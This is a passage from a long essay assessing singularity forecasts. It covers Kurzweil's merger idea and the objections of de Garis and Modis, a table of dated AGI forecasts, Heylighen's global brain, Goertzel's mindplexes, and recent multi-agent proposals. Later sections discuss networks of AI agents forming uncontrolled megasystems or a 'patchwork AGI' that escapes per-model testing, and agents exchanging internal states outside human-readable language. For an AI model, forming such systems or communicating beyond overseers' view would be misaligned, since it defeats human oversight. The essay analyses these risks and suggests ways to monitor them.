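These devices greatly help people who cannot speak, move or see, but they do not yet let healthy people do anything they can't do with a keyboard and screen. Better electrodes may not be enough to change that. Ordinary speech carries only about 15 bits a second, at one bit per character. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that many human activities, from typing to memorising cards, have an information rate of about 10 bits a second. If people form intentions that slowly, they would leave most of a faster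 connection's capacity unused.

Kurzweil would answer that his nanobots carry messages and also add artificial circuits that take part in the thinking. Vinge recognized how hard that is. He wrote that sticking a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it", and suggested animal experiments in which the grid is present while the embryo's brain develops. Nobody has yet built a nanobot that can do what Kurzweil describes, so his date for the merger depends on a technology that has no trend to extrapolate.

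### De Garis's objection that the human part becomes negligible

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, accepts that computing will keep improving, but thinks this means the human part of a merger would soon cease to matter. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) reports his argument that known physics would allow a single grain of sand to compute far more than the whole human race does now, so if a person merged with such a machine, the machine would soon do practically all the thinking.

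Kurzweil's own assumptions lead to the same proportions. If the machine part starts at 1% of the brain's capacity and doubles every year, it overtakes the brain in under seven years. Ten years after that, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the combined capacity.

Kurzweil does not dispute the arithmetic, but he replies that the machines will still be human because they will grow out of human civilisation and carry it on. He adds that looking after people who stay biological would take only a trivial share of the available resources. This shows that a machine civilisation could support people, but not that they would have any say in it. His first point depends on what we are willing to call human, and de Garis could call the machines human without changing his prediction. Kurzweil's reply also leaves open whether the original person would survive merging with a machine.

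A better reply is that a small part can still be in charge, as a driver supplies almost none of a car's power but decides where it goes. To stay in charge, though, the small part has to keep up with the rest. Vinge recommended human-computer chess teams in 1993, and their record is discouraging. In an online tournament in 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Over the next decade or so, chess programs improved until a human partner added very little. But the goal in chess is fixed, so the human could contribute only moves. Elsewhere people could keep supplying the goals, which is the most plausible lasting role for the biological part of a hybrid.

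Kurzweil's schedule also leaves a gap between AI matching people, which he expects in 2029, and the link to the cloud, which he expects only in the 2030s. For some years, machines would be pulling ahead of people who had no way to join them. *Future Technology*, an account of a discussion of a film about Kurzweil, describes a slide by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, that fits this situation. It shows an oncoming train, and the caption asks whether anyone would care to stand in front of it and try to hitch a lift.

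### Modis's objection that the curve levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, rejects the exponential curve itself. Part of the dispute concerns Kurzweil's chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps shrink from two billion years to fourteen years. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends just connect arbitrarily chosen dots. Kurzweil defended the chart in 2005 by saying that he had combined fifteen lists by different people and found the same acceleration in all of them.

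Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, pointed out that the lists came from two of his own articles and were not fifteen independent sources. One list consisted of his own guesses. For another, the author had supplied only the events, and Modis had added the dates. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Some of the rest were also weak, including a biology professor's class assignment that is no longer online.

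The chart has a deeper problem that more lists would not fix, which is that its design guarantees some of the shrinking in the gaps between events. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. If both events are in the past, the gap after an event 1,000 years ago can be at most 1,000 years, and the gap after an event 20 years ago at most 20. People also remember recent events in finer detail, so a scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar chart that pointed to a singularity in 1500. The data on computing do not have this flaw, because anyone can measure the speed and price of an old machine.

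Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, makes the more general argument that natural growth follows a logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, this curve is almost identical to an exponential. At a fraction p of the ceiling, the matching exponential is too high by a factor of p/(1 − p) of the curve's value, which is 1% when p is 1/100 and 15% when p is about 1/8. An early forecaster therefore cannot tell from the data alone that a ceiling exists.

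Kurzweil also cannot tell where the ceiling on growth is. Modis tried to estimate it from the "knee", the point where Kurzweil says an exponential becomes explosive. Modis noted that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when you rescale the graph. He then redefined the knee as the moment when growth begins to have a serious effect on society, and inferred from examples such as US oil production that the ceiling is at most 14 times higher than the level at that moment. If that held for computing, there would be no singularity. But Modis derives this physical limit from a subjective judgement about when an effect became serious.

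Some of his own forecasts from the same chapter were too low. He expected the share of people using the Internet outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, with any further wave of growth coming only after a long lull. By 2025, about three-quarters of the world's population was online. He also expected transistor counts to level off at less than eight times the roughly three billion on the largest Intel processor then due for release. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 graphics processor, has 80 billion.

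Kurzweil answered in a comment printed with Modis's chapter. He said he had never claimed that all exponential trends last, only that basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, continue to grow exponentially as one method replaces another. He estimated that the physical limits of computing were trillions of times above the level at the time. He also stressed improvements in software, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this speedup, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

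Modis replies that a cascade of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Kurzweil agrees that the larger curve will flatten eventually, and they disagree only about the level at which it will do so. In his comment on the chapter, Vinge identified the key question as how much computing and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far.

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis's update after twenty years, reports that the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic trend puts the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. The missing milestones are evidence against a smooth exponential trend, but Modis himself decides what qualifies, and someone else might have counted the smartphone or deep learning. *Links between Entropy,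 Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) still has to assume that all the milestones, from the first stars to the Internet, are of comparable importance.

### The record of dated forecasts

Good thought his forecast for the twentieth century was only more likely than not to come true, so its failure is mild evidence against his judgement. Vinge gave firm dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge's forecast period, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended.

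Present forecasts differ partly because they concern different things. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which requires a system to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and play an old video game. Its question about the first general AI system has harder criteria, which include assembling a model car from instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts when AI will outperform the best human programmers and when superintelligence will follow. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) put both in 2027, although several of its authors had later median forecasts.

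| Forecast | What should arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 (failed) |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything any human can | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity through merging | 2045 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 scenario | Superhuman programmer, then superintelligence | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
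| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI above the 90th-percentile professional | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The institute's dates come from its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They are medians that assume such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Kurzweil's date of 2029 once looked eccentric but now falls between the two Metaculus dates. However, the AI he describes would have to meet a higher standard than either Metaculus question sets.

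Kurzweil's general record is harder to score. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right, but independent estimates are lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of them have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to falsify. For example, his claim that computers would disappear by 2010, if he didn't mean it literally, amounts to saying that digital devices would get smaller and more popular. Some of his more specific predictions were plainly wrong, such as his 1999 prediction that life expectancy would be over a hundred by 2019.

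The 2029 forecast has at least one strict test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules require two-hour interviews with a panel of judges, which makes the test much harder than fooling someone in a brief chat.

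## A global brain made of people and computers

Proponents of a global brain expect an intelligence to emerge from all the people and computers linked by the Internet, with no one in control of it. The people and computers could remain ordinary, because only the network as a whole would surpass human ability. Kurzweil instead expects people to become more intelligent individually, as each brain gains its own link to the cloud.

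### Where the idea came from

The main proponent of the global brain is Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels. His historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, begins with the old comparison between society and a living body. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer developed this comparison extensively but saw one large difference. An animal's consciousness is concentrated in its nervous system, while a society's is spread across all its members, and Spencer knew of nothing in society that resembled a brain.

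In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. He expected this shared knowledge to bring world peace. Wikipedia now provides much of what he described, but world peace has not followed. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, had a more mystical vision. He believed communication was wrapping the Earth in a layer of thought, the noosphere, which would become "a sort of super-consciousness". The Vatican suppressed his major works, which were published only after his death in 1955.

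Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, connected the global brain to evolution. In 1977 he introduced the idea of a metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as when cells became organisms. He predicted that humans would make the next transition by linking their nervous systems directly.

The British physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in a 1982 book. He and a later writer, Gottfried Mayer-Kress, argued that a new level of organisation might be near because the human population was approaching 10 billion, about the number of neurons the brain was thought to have. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and points out that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. Even an exact match would have been weak evidence, since the human liver has more than 100 billion cells but cannot think.

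Heylighen joined Turchin's research project in 1990 and founded a discussion group on the global brain with Goertzel in 1996. He became director of the Global Brain Institute when it was founded in 2012, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019). CLEA, the Brussels research centre that houses the institute, credits a large donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation for the institute's creation.

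### Why Heylighen doubts a lone superintelligence

Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, accepts that technology will produce an explosion of intelligence but argues that this intelligence will be spread across all the people and machines that the Internet connects, rather than held in a single AI.

One of his reasons is that intelligence depends on constant, rich interaction with the world through senses and movement, as he argues in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his reply to Chalmers. A program improving itself in isolation would lack this interaction. A network of people, computers and other devices already has billions of eyes and hands.

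This is a better argument against an isolated AI than against a single one. A company could connect one AI to millions of cameras, robots and users. The system would then have all the interaction Heylighen asks for, and the company could still control it.

*The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), which Heylighen wrote with his doctoral student Johan Bollen, gives a second reason. AI had long struggled because intelligent behaviour requires an enormous number of common-sense facts, and programmers could not write them all down. Heylighen and Bollen expected millions of web users to supply them instead. They were right about the source, since language models got much of their knowledge from text that people put on the web. But developers can copy that text and train a single model on it, so knowledge that comes from many people doesn't have to stay spread among them.

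### Traces in a shared medium

A global brain needs some way to coordinate its members without a manager. Heylighen's answer is stigmergy, in which people coordinate through traces left in a shared medium. Ants do this when they follow a scent trail to food and strengthen it with their own scent. On Wikipedia, one person writes a short article, a second adds a missing date, and a third corrects the date, without anyone assigning the work. By 2010, volunteers had written over three million articles in English this way.

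Stigmergy can spread errors just as easily. A false rumour on a social network is also a trace that prompts further action, and each repost makes the next more likely. Wikipedia limits this problem because anyone can undo an edit and editors demand sources. Its success is therefore evidence that stigmergy works when combined with rules for removing bad traces, and many networks lack such rules.

### How a network could think

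Wikipedia is a shared memory, but Heylighen wanted a network that could also think. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, he complains that earlier proposals did not make clear how a network would learn, solve problems or discover new concepts. He and Bollen, in their 1996 paper, based the steps toward such a network on Turchin's account of how nervous systems evolved. They compared the web of the time to an animal with fixed reflexes, because its links changed only when a person edited a page. The next levels would be learning, thinking and "metarationality", the ability to change how one thinks by creating new concepts.

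They proposed a method of thinking called spreading activation. Their example is a search for why a dog keeps licking a mirror. The explanation might be in a document about animals that like to touch glass, but a search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss it if the document contains none of those words. With spreading activation, each search term passes some of its activation along its links: from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching", from "mirror" to "glass", and from there to documents. Each document's activation is the sum of what it receives.

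Suppose each term starts with an activation of 1 and each link passes on half. The document about animals and glass receives 0.25 along each of three paths, or 0.75 in total. A page about mirrors that is linked only to "mirror" receives 0.5, so the more useful document ranks higher. Heylighen and Bollen wanted small programs called agents to carry this activation around the web. The agents would copy themselves wherever the links branched and stop when their activation fell too low, which would prevent them from multiplying like a virus.

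They also expected software to look for gaps and contradictions in what the network stored, then ask the person most likely to know the answer. With implants like those in Turchin's prediction, a half-formed thought could pass from one brain into the network, develop there and return with an answer. Like Kurzweil's merger, this exchange would require brain implants far more advanced than any that exist.

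### Links that strengthen with use

Spreading activation only works well if the links reflect real associations. Heylighen and Bollen proposed to let the web learn these from its visitors, much as a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. Bollen and Heylighen, in *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, tested three rules:

- Frequency: when a visitor follows the link from page A to page B, that link gains 1.
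- Symmetry: the reverse link, from B to A, gains 0.3.
- Transitivity: if the visitor then goes from B to C, a direct link from A to C gains 0.5.

Each page lists its links in order of strength. Suppose page A is about dogs, B about pets and C about animal diseases, and every link starts with a strength of zero. Ten visitors go from A to B to C. Six more then notice the new link from A to C and follow it.

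| Link | After 1 visitor | After 10 visitors | After 6 more use the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B to C | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A to C | 0.5 | 5 | 11 |
| B to A | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| C to B | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The page on animal diseases now comes first in the list on the dog page, although no author put a link there. The frequency rule alone could not have done this, because it only strengthens existing links.

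Bollen and Heylighen ran two experiments with the 150 most common English nouns in place of pages. Each had over 600 online participants, who moved from word to word by choosing the one that seemed most closely associated with the current word. The links started in random order, so the first suggestions for "mind" were "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices, the top suggestions were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The words also formed sensible groups, such as one for time and another for society.

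The experiments show that simple local rules can collect associations that people already share, but not that the rules can find the best answer to a question, since the participants were following associations and not looking for anything. The experiments also used single words, which are much simpler than web pages.

The rules also favor links already at the top of the list, because those attract more clicks and so stay there. Bollen and Heylighen expected this to shut out new links, but found that symmetry and transitivity had introduced at least six of the twenty strongest. New links could therefore reach the top, though the result doesn't show how many good ones never did.

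A more basic problem is that the rules count clicks, and people click on false or useless things. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs*, a page by the same two researchers, describes a later version that would also consider how interesting visitors found each page. Heylighen's *The Global Brain* describes a simulation in which people and devices pass problems and opportunities to one another, and a link strengthens when someone benefits from what it delivers. Benefit is a better measure than clicks, but the rule works only if it also counts losses, since a fraudster benefits when a victim's details reach him.

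In 1996, Bollen and Heylighen designed rules that each web server could apply locally to learn from users' clicks, because nothing controlled the web above the level of individual servers. Search engines and recommendation systems now learn from clicks on a vast scale, but companies such as Google collect the records centrally and choose what their systems reward. These companies therefore own the part of the global brain that learns best, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one is in control.

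### Four godlike abilities

Heylighen expects the network to gain practical versions of four powers that people traditionally ascribed to God. In 2013 he thought this likely within a few decades. HuffPost (2014) lists the developments that are supposed to produce each power.

| Ability | What Heylighen means by it | What is supposed to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing whatever we need to solve our problems | AI, better-structured web data, online courses |
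| Omnipresence | Being available everywhere at all times | Connected objects, wearable computers, cloud computing |
| Omnipotence | Supplying any product or service almost free | Robots, 3D printing, connected objects |
| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness of the greatest number | Education, abundance, closer connections between people |

The first three are abilities, but the fourth is a goal, and it does not follow from the others. A network that can make anything at almost no cost can also make weapons that way. HuffPost admits that omnibenevolence is the hardest to justify, and relies on the observation that people become less violent as they grow richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. Even if that holds for people, it does not show what a network of people and machines will aim at.

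Heylighen also expects problems along the way. The tight connections that make the network powerful could let one failure set off others. "Psychological parasites" could spread through it and make people lose touch with reality, human abilities could fade through disuse, and rapid change could provoke a conservative backlash. He proposes a "global immune system" as one precaution. But for such a system to fight false ideas, someone would have to decide which ideas are false, and whoever did so would have great power over a network that is supposed to have no controller.

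### Is the idea testable?

There is no agreed measure of the network's intelligence, so a proponent can count almost any new online service as progress. Specific predictions are easier to check. Heylighen's 2007 paper *The Global Superorganism* predicted that machines would take over the distribution of goods, that computer networks would gain a kind of immune system, and that people everywhere would come to agree on values and standards. Automated warehouses and software that detects attacks partly fit the first two predictions, but both technologies already existed in 2007. The consensus on values, the boldest of the three predictions, has not appeared.

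Heylighen conceded in the same paper that a weaker theory of social evolution could probably explain most of these developments. He defended the comparison with an organism because it directs attention to parts, such as an immune system, that have no obvious counterpart in non-living systems. The comparison is therefore useful for generating ideas, but it does not show that humanity is becoming a single organism. In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, the political scientist David Ronfeldt thinks it has become more likely that several competing superorganisms will exist far into the future.

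### Conflict and shared goals

In 2002 Heylighen hoped that the global brain would help eliminate conflicts, as Utopia or Dystopia's *Why the Global Brain needs a Therapist* (2013) recounts. His own work gives reasons to doubt this. Biologists think transitions like the one from cells to organisms are rare because free riders can benefit from cooperation without contributing. Heylighen accepts that this is why humanity is not yet a superorganism.

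He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a solution in 1995. Members of a closely connected group tend to adopt the majority's views, so a lone free rider faces strong pressure to conform. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then outcompete others, and better communication lets the cooperating groups grow until they cover the world.

The last step is the weakest. Competition between groups selects for cooperation only while there are several groups, and a single worldwide group would have no rivals. Pressure to conform enforces bad rules as well as good ones. If people mostly talk to those who already agree with them, that pressure could produce many hostile groups, which is closer to Ronfeldt's expectation than to Heylighen's.

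Information makes cooperation easier because sharing a fact does not use it up. Heylighen and Bollen thought this largely removed the conflict over knowledge between individuals and the network. Goals are harder to combine. Two countries can share every map of a river and still both want the water. Heylighen and Bollen acknowledged that a superorganism would need a common system of values, but considered the obstacles so great that they declined to predict whether it would get one.

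Heylighen models control without a controller on the market, where prices balance supply and demand although nobody plans the result. But a system without a controller can still favor some of its members over others. A market responds most to people with money, and its prices leave out harms such as pollution unless a government makes someone pay for them.

### Vinge's two network scenarios

Vinge's Internet scenario, in which humanity and its networks together become superhuman, is close to Heylighen's. In 2010 Vinge wrote that people with access to the cloud were already evidence of radical intellectual change. He liked this route because it gave some hope that "something like humanity" could guide later progress. But he also noted that there can never be more than a few billion people in the network, while its machines have much more room to grow. De Garis's objection to Kurzweil therefore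 applies here too, because people could become a negligible part of the network.

Digital Gaia gives people a smaller role from the start. Vinge imagined sensors, processors and devices that can act on their surroundings, all networked and built into nearly every object. The name recalls James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis that the Earth regulates its own temperature and atmosphere like a living thing. In Karl Schroeder's novel *The Sunless Countries*, which Vinge cites, motes of dust can evolve an aircraft on the spot when someone asks for one. Vinge called Digital Gaia a clear-cut, credible path to the singularity, and joked that its religious counterpart would be animism, the belief that objects have spirits, rather than the apocalypse.

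Connected devices have since become common, but to produce superhuman intelligence, as in Vinge's scenario, they must also solve problems together that none of them could solve alone. A billion connected thermostats that each only control the temperature of one room would not meet this requirement.

### Goertzel's three phases

In *Mindplexes* (2003), Goertzel divides the development of a global brain into three phases. In the first, computers and networks help people share ideas, as they already did in 2003. In the second, the Internet becomes a coherent mind or a set of minds. The third is the full singularity, after which our present psychology and culture would matter as little as a goose's do to modern society.

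He also suggests a way to recognise the second phase. In 2003, the best explanations of events on the Internet referred to particular websites or email viruses. In the second phase, the best explanation of any part would refer to the whole. This test is more precise than most claims about the global brain, but financial markets already meet a version of it, since traders often explain one share's fall by the fall of the whole market.

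Goertzel combines the network and the AI that Heylighen sets against each other. He thinks AI programs acting for websites, users, companies and governments will largely bring about the second phase, with clusters of powerful AI servers directing the whole network. Those clusters might be mindplexes, and so might the entire network. His global brain is therefore partly a product of AGI, so he also has to ask how to give its AIs good goals, a problem Heylighen's version was meant to avoid.

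Goertzel argues that belonging to a larger mind need be no more oppressive than belonging to a social group. Few people want to be a neuron in someone else's brain, but he says humans are too complex and flexible to do a neuron's job. Heylighen likewise argues that a global superorganism would increase freedom and diversity.

Both replies assume that members can refuse or leave. Heylighen and Bollen imagined that people might have to supply knowledge in return for using the network. That sounds fair while the network is a convenience, but once work, shopping and medical care all depend on it, people have little choice about accepting its terms, even if nobody forces them.

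### After large language models

The spread of language models has changed the argument, because many people now ask an AI their questions instead of following links between pages. The philosopher Susan Schneider took up the idea in lectures at the University of Lisbon in June 2024. Schneider (2024) argues that many humans are becoming nodes in a global brain network, and sees this largely as a danger. Her "AI Megasystem Control Problem" is that AI services from different companies may organise themselves into larger systems that nobody understands and that current AI safety methods do not cover.

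Financial markets have already shown how this can happen with much simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Testing each program alone would not have revealed the problem. The crash shows that connected programs can produce an effect nobody intended, but it is far from showing that they can form anything like a mind.

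Heylighen has also become more concerned about the network's effects on its members. In 2023 he and Shima Beigi described a "techno-social dilemma", in which a constant stream of disconnected and often alarming information leaves people anxious and unable to see where the world is going. This resembles the loss of contact with reality that he warned of ten years earlier.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, offers a more hopeful version. In a talk at Harvard in November 2025, he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system and compared it to Lovelock's Gaia. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive.

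Weyl is right that societies can do things no individual could, such as building a jet engine or eradicating smallpox. But Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires a system to far outperform anything that exists now, so present-day society cannot qualify. And if superintelligence is thousands of years old, its existence cannot cause a singularity. Weyl's claim works better as advice about how to build AI than as a prediction.

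## Mindplexes and societies of AI minds

Weyl is willing to call a society superintelligent because it can do things that no individual could. Goertzel's mindplex has to meet a higher standard, because the group must have a mind of its own while its members keep theirs. Goertzel took the name from a suggestion by Yudkowsky and defined the idea loosely in 2003, with two conditions:

1. Each member is an intelligent system with its own "theater of consciousness" and its own control system, and the members often exchange large amounts of information.
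2. The collective also has a powerful control system and an active theater of consciousness.

The theater metaphor comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In it, most mental work happens offstage, and the few things that reach the stage become available to every part of the mind at once. By this standard, a group has a theater if a few shared contents take up most of its attention and all its members can use them. Whether the group would also feel anything is a separate question. *Integrated information theory*, for example, holds that only one level of a system can be conscious, as *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017) explains.

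Some people told Goertzel that human minds or social groups are already mindplexes. He replied that in a healthy person the whole dominates, and any subpersonalities serve it. In a social group the members dominate, because the group thinks more crudely than they do and acts mostly through them. In a mindplex neither the whole nor its members dominate, and both are very capable.

Goertzel doesn't explain how to measure dominance. One rough test is who prevails when a member and the whole disagree. By this test, neither a state nor its citizens dominate, since the state can make citizens pay tax and they can vote its government out. But a state still isn't a mindplex, because it has nothing like a single place where its thinking happens.

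### Psynese, a language for exchanging thoughts

Goertzel described two routes to a mindplex. One links people tightly through an AI that supplies the shared theater. The other links AIs that communicate more richly than human language allows, and he considered it much easier.

He worked out the AI route for Novamente, an AGI design that his team had about a quarter implemented in 2003. Novamente stores knowledge as "Atoms", which are concepts and the links between them. Each Atom carries a value that helps determine how much of the system's resources it gets. Novamente's theater is the small, shifting set of Atoms that takes up most of those resources at any moment.

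Two Novamentes could send each other Atoms instead of sentences. But an Atom's meaning lies mostly in its links to other Atoms, whose meanings depend on further links, so a system might have to send a copy of its whole mind to convey one thought exactly.

Psynese avoids this with a shared vocabulary of Atoms that approximate the community's most important concepts. A special Novamente, the vocabulary server, stores them. To tell another system that a bridge is dangerous, the sender can link the shared Atom for "bridge" to the shared Atom for "dangerous". If that meaning of "dangerous" doesn't fit, the sender can borrow an Atom for it from another vocabulary, or send its own Atom with links that explain it, perhaps to the shared Atoms for "cracked" and "overloaded". It stops explaining once the shared meanings are close enough. The receiver doesn't have to parse grammar or work out what "it"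 refers to.

Goertzel accepted that rich communication alone might not produce a collective mind, so he proposed giving each vocabulary server a full mind with its own goals. The contents of this mind would be a kind of weighted average of the community's thoughts, and it would influence the members by changing the language they think in. He concluded that this clearly meets the definition of a mindplex.

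That conclusion hasn't been justified, because a lexicographer also summarises how a community uses words and influences how it will use them, yet her thoughts are not the community's thoughts. A vocabulary server would be just another powerful member of the group unless it was also where the members' ideas competed for attention and where the group made its decisions. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) instead proposes that a collective self would be a pattern of synchrony among communicating agents, located in none of them. On that view, a server that could keep thinking after the members stopped communicating would not be the group's mind.

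Mindplexes could also be members of larger mindplexes, and Goertzel thought the AI clusters in his global brain probably would be. The balance between the members and the whole would then have to hold at every level.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a successor to Novamente that keeps the store of Atoms and adds programs that can rewrite it. The working systems most similar to Psynese, however, use language models. When two language-model agents talk, the sender converts its internal state into words and the receiver converts the words back, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls the "language bottleneck". *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) removes this step between two agents by passing the sender's internal numerical states directly to the receiver. In LatentMAS, agents pass on the stored results of their earlier processing, which build up into what *Task-Oriented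 Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calls an "evolving shared latent working memory". A shared memory could be part of a theater, but it has no goals and does not control anything.

### Linking people

On the human route, an AI at the centre of the network would hold ideas that many people had built, develop new ones from them and use these to guide people towards its own goals. Goertzel stressed that the AI would force nobody, though anyone who wanted to use the same databases and vocabulary as other people would have to take part. Direct links to the brain could later make this exchange of ideas more like Psynese.

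According to *Coalescing Minds* (2012), artificial connections between brains could just improve communication, or they could merge the minds into one, like a split-brain operation in reverse. A complete merger would not be a mindplex, because the members would no longer have minds of their own.

Experiments are still at the simple end of that range. Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* reports that people playing a game received instructions from other people's brains and learned to follow the more accurate sender. In another experiment, three primates with implants used a shared computer to move a cursor together. The animals cooperated, but no part of the system had its own goal above theirs.

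### A looser definition

In *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2020) kept the requirement that both the members and the global brain have theaters of consciousness. They proposed that designers learn from accounts of non-ordinary consciousness, and that AI run on blockchains, which are records shared among many computers, to support a global brain. A blockchain can help members agree on a record without a central owner, though this is much easier than forming a mind.

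*The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024) defines a mindplex more loosely, as a collection of minds, each with its own goals and knowledge, that can connect much more closely than people can. Two members might inject thoughts into each other, lend each other clones to consult, or temporarily adopt each other's goals. They might also fuse and later separate, changed by the experience. This definition doesn't require the collection as a whole to have a lasting mind, so many more systems would qualify.

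In the same book, Goertzel predicts that a global brain of humans, narrow AIs and early AGIs will reach superintelligence, but that no individual AGI will do so alone. He compares present-day society's mind to that of a young child who cannot yet follow concrete logic and has never encountered language or books. He therefore expects this collective mind to need much more development before it can match the minds of its members.

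### A plural intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also reject the idea of one machine that bootstraps itself far beyond everyone else. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be "plural, social", with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

They argue partly from history, saying that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that writing and law created institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was.

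They also point to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. In a study that two of the three co-wrote, models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced internal debates in which different perspectives questioned and corrected one another. The researchers strengthened this conversational style and concluded that it explains part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but they did so more when training rewarded only correct answers.

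Evans and colleagues expect agents to extend this process by copying themselves. An agent facing a hard problem could start several copies, give each a different part and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. People would keep such a society in order with institutions like courts, where the role of judge matters more than who fills it.

The historical argument has an important gap. Humans had to become more intelligent through groups because they could not enlarge or copy their brains, but developers can enlarge a model. The internal debates suggest that reasoning benefits from several perspectives, but also that one model can supply them itself. A single superintelligence might then get many of the benefits of a society without belonging to one.

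### Patchwork AGI and why it could arrive unnoticed

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the arrival of AGI. In its scenario, called patchwork AGI, general ability first appears in a network of narrower agents rather than in any single agent.

For example, a group of AI agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. If such networks could do nearly all intellectual work, they would amount to an AGI.

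The economic argument is that the best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another make this easier. How soon a patchwork AGI appears depends partly on the cost of deploying agents. The network will remain sparse if that cost stays high, but could grow faster than safety measures if it falls close to zero.

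Such an AGI could arrive unnoticed because developers test systems one at a time. The network could reach general ability even though no single agent had it, with no launch date and no owner responsible for testing the whole. Skills might accumulate slowly, or a better coordinating program might suddenly make existing agents far more useful together. Schneider has a closely related worry about opaque megasystems.

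Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form that exchange unusually large amounts of information. People could also be part of the network, supplying expert knowledge or physical work while the agents set the objectives. Tomašev and colleagues would still call this patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

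The scenario becomes less likely if individual models overcome their gaps in ability before networks learn to fill them. The paper says that most models could not handle software tasks that take people more than three hours. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has since estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A single general model might therefore arrive before such a network, although specialists could still be cheaper.

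Genewein and colleagues start where the patchwork scenario ends, with groups whose members are already AGIs. They foresee automated companies whose goals could differ from those of any member. Human companies need layers of managers because no chief executive can talk to every employee. An AGI chief executive could, so a very large organisation might need few layers.

Genewein and colleagues expect specialisation to bring savings, but these are mostly absent today. They observe that the specialists in current AI groups are often the same general model with different instructions, and that much of the gain from using a group comes from doing several things at once.

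### Which of them would be mindplexes

| Proposed system | Do members have minds of their own? | Does the whole have one? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
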